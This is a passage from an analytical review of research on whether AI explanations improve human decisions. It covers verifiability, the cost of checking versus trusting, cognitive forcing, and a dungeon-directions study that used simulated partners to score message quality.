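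This contrast supports the idea that explanations help only when there is room for improvement, but the result for random highlighting complicates it. Highlighting random words doesn't show why the model made its prediction, yet it produced about 70% of the gain from highlighting the important ones. The remaining 3 points could be partly or wholly due to chance, since the intervals overlap. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from something other than the explanation's content. People may have read more carefully when some words were coloured, or they may have trusted the AI more because the highlighting looked like an explanation.

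If an AI is better at a task than the people using it, explanations could raise people's accuracy just by increasing their trust in the AI. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, raise this doubt about a group of experiments, including Lai and Tan's, in which explanations improved on predictions alone. The AI was much more accurate than the people in all of these experiments, and people with explanations never did better than the AI by itself.

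An explanation may also fail to help even when there is room for improvement. The age-guessing experiment left plenty of room, but the heatmaps made no detectable difference. Guo and colleagues' evidence comes from two experiments whose results were already known. Their case would be more convincing if someone estimated the room for improvement in a dozen new tasks and then predicted where explanations would help.

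### Checking has to be cheaper than trusting

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that highlighted paths reduced over-reliance only in hard mazes. A likely reason is that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting it.

As an invented example, suppose the AI's answer is right for four mazes out of five, and a person considers a wrong answer as bad as losing 100 seconds. Accepting every answer is then as bad as losing 0.2 × 100 = 20 seconds per maze on average. Following the highlighted path through a hard maze takes 5 seconds, but one time in five the path runs into a wall and the person has to spend 40 seconds solving the maze, so the average is 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 13 seconds. In an easy maze, following the path takes 3 seconds and solving the maze takes 6.

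| Average cost in seconds | Accept the answer | Solve the maze | Check the highlighted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze | 20 | 40 | 13 |
| Easy maze | 20 | 6 | 4 |

In the hard maze, people do best to accept the AI's answer unless they have the highlighting, which makes checking the better option. The highlighting therefore prevents mistakes. People are better off solving the easy maze themselves than trusting the AI, so they have little reason to over-rely on it. There, the highlighting saves them about two seconds but doesn't make them more accurate.

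By the same reasoning, people should check more when mistakes do more harm, even if the explanation stays the same. A null result from an online task with little at stake may therefore not apply to a hospital.

But an explanation can also make people feel that they don't need to check. When Warren and colleagues gave people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, those who also read its reasons were much less likely to open all the source documents. Reading the reasons took less effort than reading the documents, but the reasons came from the same AI as the verdict. A highlighted path is different because anyone can compare it with the walls of the maze.

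### People have to be able to verify the answer

Fok and Weld's central argument is that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer.

They illustrate the point with two explanations in the same format. In one, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that confirms it. In the other, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A reader has to read the whole review to discover this, so the highlighting saves no work.

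Perfect verification would make even a poor AI useful. Suppose that a task has so many possible answers that a person and an AI almost never make the same mistake. If the person can always tell whether the AI is right, and otherwise works alone, then

accuracy together = a + (1 − a) × h

where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's. With an AI that is right only 10% of the time, someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82%, and someone who is right 50% of the time would reach 55%.

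To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier papers and mark which ones made verification possible. They count a test as a success if people with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone.

| Could people verify the answer? | Tests | Clear successes | Successes with or without an explanation | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
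| No | 24 | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The split is remarkably clear, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, already knowing the results. Their definition of success is also stricter than usefulness. One of their 21 failures is the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on the fat content of meals, in which explanations made people more accurate, but still slightly less accurate than the simulated AI.

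Guo and colleagues reply that verifiability matters only insofar as the explanation itself reveals the right answer. An explanation can also help people make better use of what they already know or can see. Their example is a summary of the AI's accuracy. A doctor can't use it to verify any single answer, but she may learn from it that the AI is unreliable and that her own knowledge of the patient deserves more weight.

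Guo and colleagues are right as a matter of logic, but their own evidence is thin. The highlighted hotel reviews are a weak counterexample to the theory. Highlighting a few words raised accuracy by 10 points even though it can't prove that a review is fake, but random highlighting did almost as well, so the gain may have had little to do with the explanation. The dermatologists who gained 2.8 points from explanations of an AI's melanoma diagnoses are a better candidate, although they too may just have accepted more of the AI's advice.

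Part of the disagreement is about the word "verify". Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree, and suggest that an explanation showing 90% of a path through a maze might still make checking easy enough to help. The theory is hard to disprove if anything that makes an answer easier to judge counts as partial verification. But if an explanation has to settle the answer, the theory is probably too strong. It would rule out help with most of the decisions people want AI for, including those that depend on whether a defendant will commit another crime in the next two years, which nobody can verify today.

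The theory offers a reason why faithfulness scores are a poor guide to people's decisions. A highlighted path proves that a maze has a solution no matter how the AI found the path, so an unfaithful explanation can be as useful as a faithful one for a single decision. Fok and Weld limit this claim to decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people find faults in a model, as LIME helped the students discover that a classifier was relying on snow.

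### People have to engage with the explanation

Even a conclusive explanation helps only people who read it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI. Cognitive forcing methods are meant to make people think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by having them decide for themselves first.

According to Fok and Weld, the drawback is that people work more slowly, put in more effort and may be less satisfied. If people dislike being made to think, then measuring quality with a satisfaction survey is a problem, because they will give higher ratings to the version that lets them accept wrong answers.

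Making people decide first may not be enough. In Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments, getting an explanation without a recommendation helped people learn, but answering first didn't.

A related approach, evaluative AI, also leaves out the recommendation. The AI presents evidence for and against several options, and the person has to weigh it. Fok and Weld class this as a kind of cognitive forcing. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in people's decisions, and people engaged with the evidence only to a limited extent. Spending longer on an explanation may not be enough either, as Kayser and colleagues found with doctors reading chest X-rays, since the explanation may not contain the information a person needs.

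### A case where quality and usefulness rose together

*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, May 2026), a study of people giving directions, found that explanations can help, which most experiments on AI explanations had failed to find. In the study, 50 people looked at maps of 24 small dungeons and wrote messages to help a partner find the treasure. The writers could see the whole map, but the partner would see only the area around their current position. The writers produced 1,200 messages, averaging 21 words each.

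The researchers then scored every message by simulating a partner who followed it. A language model translated the message into instructions that a planning program could use, such as which way to turn and which parts of the map to aim for. The program walked through the dungeon with the same limited view as a human partner. If it got stuck, it asked the language model for a new translation. After several attempts, the message received the score

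U = −α × (average number of translations) − β × (length of the shortest successful route) + γ × (share of attempts that reached the treasure)

where α, β and γ set the weight of each part. A message scores well if the simulated partner reliably reaches the treasure by a short route without having to reinterpret what the writer meant.

For each map, Zhou and colleagues picked one message with a good score, one with a medium score and one with a bad score. Fifty new participants rated how helpful the messages were, another 150 used them to find the treasure, and 50 more searched without a message.

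Ratings rose by about 18 points and routes got 3.7 steps shorter (95% interval 3.0 to 4.3) with each increase in the messages' score, from bad to medium to good. On average, people with a message took 7.7 fewer steps than people without one. By a rough calculation from these figures, even the bad messages saved about 4 steps. The comparison between good and bad messages is stronger than the comparison with no message, because each participant used all three kinds of message, whereas the people without messages took part in a separate experiment.

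This study is good evidence against any general claim that explanation quality and usefulness are unrelated, because it had several levels of quality, a group without explanations, and a measure of what people did as well as what they thought. But the results were less uniform than the averages suggest. Better messages got higher ratings on every pair of similar maps, but how much they shortened the route varied from pair to pair.

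Of the 72 messages that people rated, 15 got high ratings although the simulated partner often failed with them, and 19 worked well in the simulation without getting high ratings. The 15 that only people liked were about twice as long, and 60% of them included exact step counts, compared with 16% of the others. People seem to have taken the detail as a sign of care, but a single misunderstood step could send the simulated partner off course. Zhou and colleagues don't report which of the two groups worked better for human partners, so the ratings may have been accurate for some of these messages.

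This case differs from AI explanations in ways that made success easier. The messages were directions, not accounts of why an AI had produced an output. People badly needed to know where the treasure was and couldn't see it, so a good message could help them a lot. They also had to act on the message, and could often tell from their surroundings whether it was leading them the right way. The people who rated the messages saw the whole map and could check the directions against the correct route, whereas someone who rates an explanation of a medical diagnosis usually doesn't know whether the diagnosis is right.

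### Building quality scores from the reader's task

The dungeon score probably worked because Zhou and colleagues defined the reader's task before asking which messages were good. They specified what the reader could see, which actions were available and what counted as success. Faithfulness scores don't take a reader into account, and the network that Kazmierczak and colleagues trained predicts people's opinions of heatmaps without reference to a task. Zhou and colleagues also tried a simpler score that favoured shorter messages, but it hardly predicted people's ratings once they took the simulation into account.

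A developer could build a similar score for explanations of an AI's output. For the factory inspectors who looked for defects with the help of heatmaps, a simulated inspector would receive the picture and the AI's output, with or without a heatmap, and decide whether to reject the product. The score would be

task-based quality = simulated performance with output and explanation − simulated performance with output alone

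The developer would need to calculate the score separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. Otherwise, if the AI is usually right, an explanation could score high just by persuading the simulated inspector to agree with the AI.

This measure forecasts an explanation's usefulness rather than measuring its quality. It is attractive because a developer can calculate it for thousands of explanations before recruiting participants. Joshi and colleagues used a similar approach to train a model to write rationales that helped another language model answer related questions, and the rationales became slightly more useful to people.

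The forecast is accurate only if the simulated reader responds to explanations as people do. In Hong and Roth's experiment, language models gained far more from an AI's explanations than people did. Zhou and colleagues checked for this kind of mismatch by having 150 people walk the routes. Any task-based score needs a similar test with explanations it ranks as good, medium and bad. The score also applies only to the task it was built for, so the factory score would have to be rebuilt and retested before anyone used it to choose explanations for radiologists.
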